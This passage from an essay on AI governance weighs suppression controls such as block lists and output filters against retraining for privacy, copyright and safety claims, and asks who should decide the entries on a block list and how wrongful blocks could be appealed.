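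A woman who finds her holiday photographs in a training set may ask the developer to erase them, and European data protection law gives people a right to erasure under certain conditions. Blocking her name would leave the photographs in the dataset. Deleting them and retraining the model would resolve that complaint, but only suppression addresses the risk that a stranger will upload another picture of her and ask the model to undress her.

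Data protection authorities have considered whether a model itself holds personal data. The European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, by any means people are reasonably likely to use, is insignificant. An output filter can lower that chance on a hosted service, but not when anyone can examine the weights directly.

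Suppression can also be too broad to protect privacy well. In 2024, noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not block the wrong date without blocking all information about him. The law gives him a right to accurate data, and blocking everything about him is a poor substitute.

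Suppression does better with a copyright demand. If the owner of Pikachu objects to new pictures of him, a block addresses the pictures directly, whereas removing official artwork from the training data might not prevent them if photographs of costumes remain. But if the owner objects to the unlicensed copying of artwork for training, a block doesn't remedy the copying that has already happened, and the owner would have to seek damages or a licence fee.

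Safety demands seem to suit suppression best, because they aim to prevent a harmful result and nobody claims to own the information. On a hosted service, checking inputs and outputs can block that result directly, as with OpenAI's check for biological risks. With open weights, filtering the training data is the better choice, at least for language models, because users can easily remove a check but have to retrain the model to restore missing knowledge.

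The paper's distinction therefore holds in all three tests, but the area of law does not reliably show which remedy is needed. A single privacy complaint can require both, and a safety rule can require different remedies for a model used through a website and one that users download. Courts and regulators would do better to specify what must stop, such as storing a photograph, showing a character or helping someone make a weapon, and then ask for evidence that the chosen control stops it.

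### Who controls the block list

Most entries on a commercial block list are the company's own choice. When OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video app in September 2025, rights holders had to ask to have their characters excluded. Within days, chief executive Sam Altman promised them controls closer to an opt-in system. In October, OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request and said representatives of other deceased public figures could also ask for exclusion. These policies changed in less than a month, after public complaints from people with lawyers and press contacts.

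An unknown illustrator has less influence over which names a company blocks. Copyright generally protects particular works but not a style, so she may have no legal right to have her name blocked, even if the model imitates her style. If the company blocks famous painters' names voluntarily, she can only ask it to add hers. Adding a name with a weight edit is quick, so the technical work is a weak excuse for refusing. Verifying her identity and checking that nobody else has a fair claim to the same name probably takes longer.

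Suppressing a name affects everyone who has it. In late 2024, ChatGPT broke off whenever an answer would have included the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and it fixed the error. The many people with that name had no obvious place to appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons and handle complaints when they remove something a user has posted. A refused prompt never becomes a post, so these rights probably don't help. If the control silently redraws part of a picture, the user may not know there is anything to contest.

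Two American laws treat wrongful removals differently. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a person whose post is removed after a copyright complaint can send a counter-notice and may get it restored. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no such procedure, and it protects platforms that remove material in good faith. Speed matters more for an intimate image than for a film clip, which justifies some of the difference, but not the lack of a review after removal.

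As the list grows, the developer pays more for computing, review and, with some controls, labelled examples. Rights holders pay for monitoring, as the publishers do under their agreement with Anthropic. Users get worse results when suppression also affects content that isn't on the list. A listing fee would cover the developer's costs, but it would favour large rights holders such as Disney over individual illustrators. It makes more sense for the company that profits from the generator to pay for ordinary requests and appeals, and for large rights holders to supply their catalogues in a usable form.

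There is a serious case for leaving these decisions to developers. They know which control works on their model, they can respond within hours, and a children's app needs a different list from a medical illustrator's tool. People can also use a detailed public list to see which names to work around. Government control of the entries is more dangerous than developer control, as the categories in China's standard show. If private companies choose differently, a user refused by one service can at least try another.

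That last argument weakens when a few services dominate, or when they all block too much because the law punishes only blocking too little. Developers also have little reason to protect people who are neither customers nor likely to sue. The case for outside rules is therefore stronger for procedure than for individual entries. A law could require companies to publish the categories they block, tell users when a control has changed a picture, answer objections by a deadline and let independent testers measure both missed targets and wrongful blocks. Developers would still choose between filters, edits and modules. Small developers would need lighter duties or a shared appeals body, because meeting a deadline that a large company handles with a dedicated team could take most of a two-person project's time.
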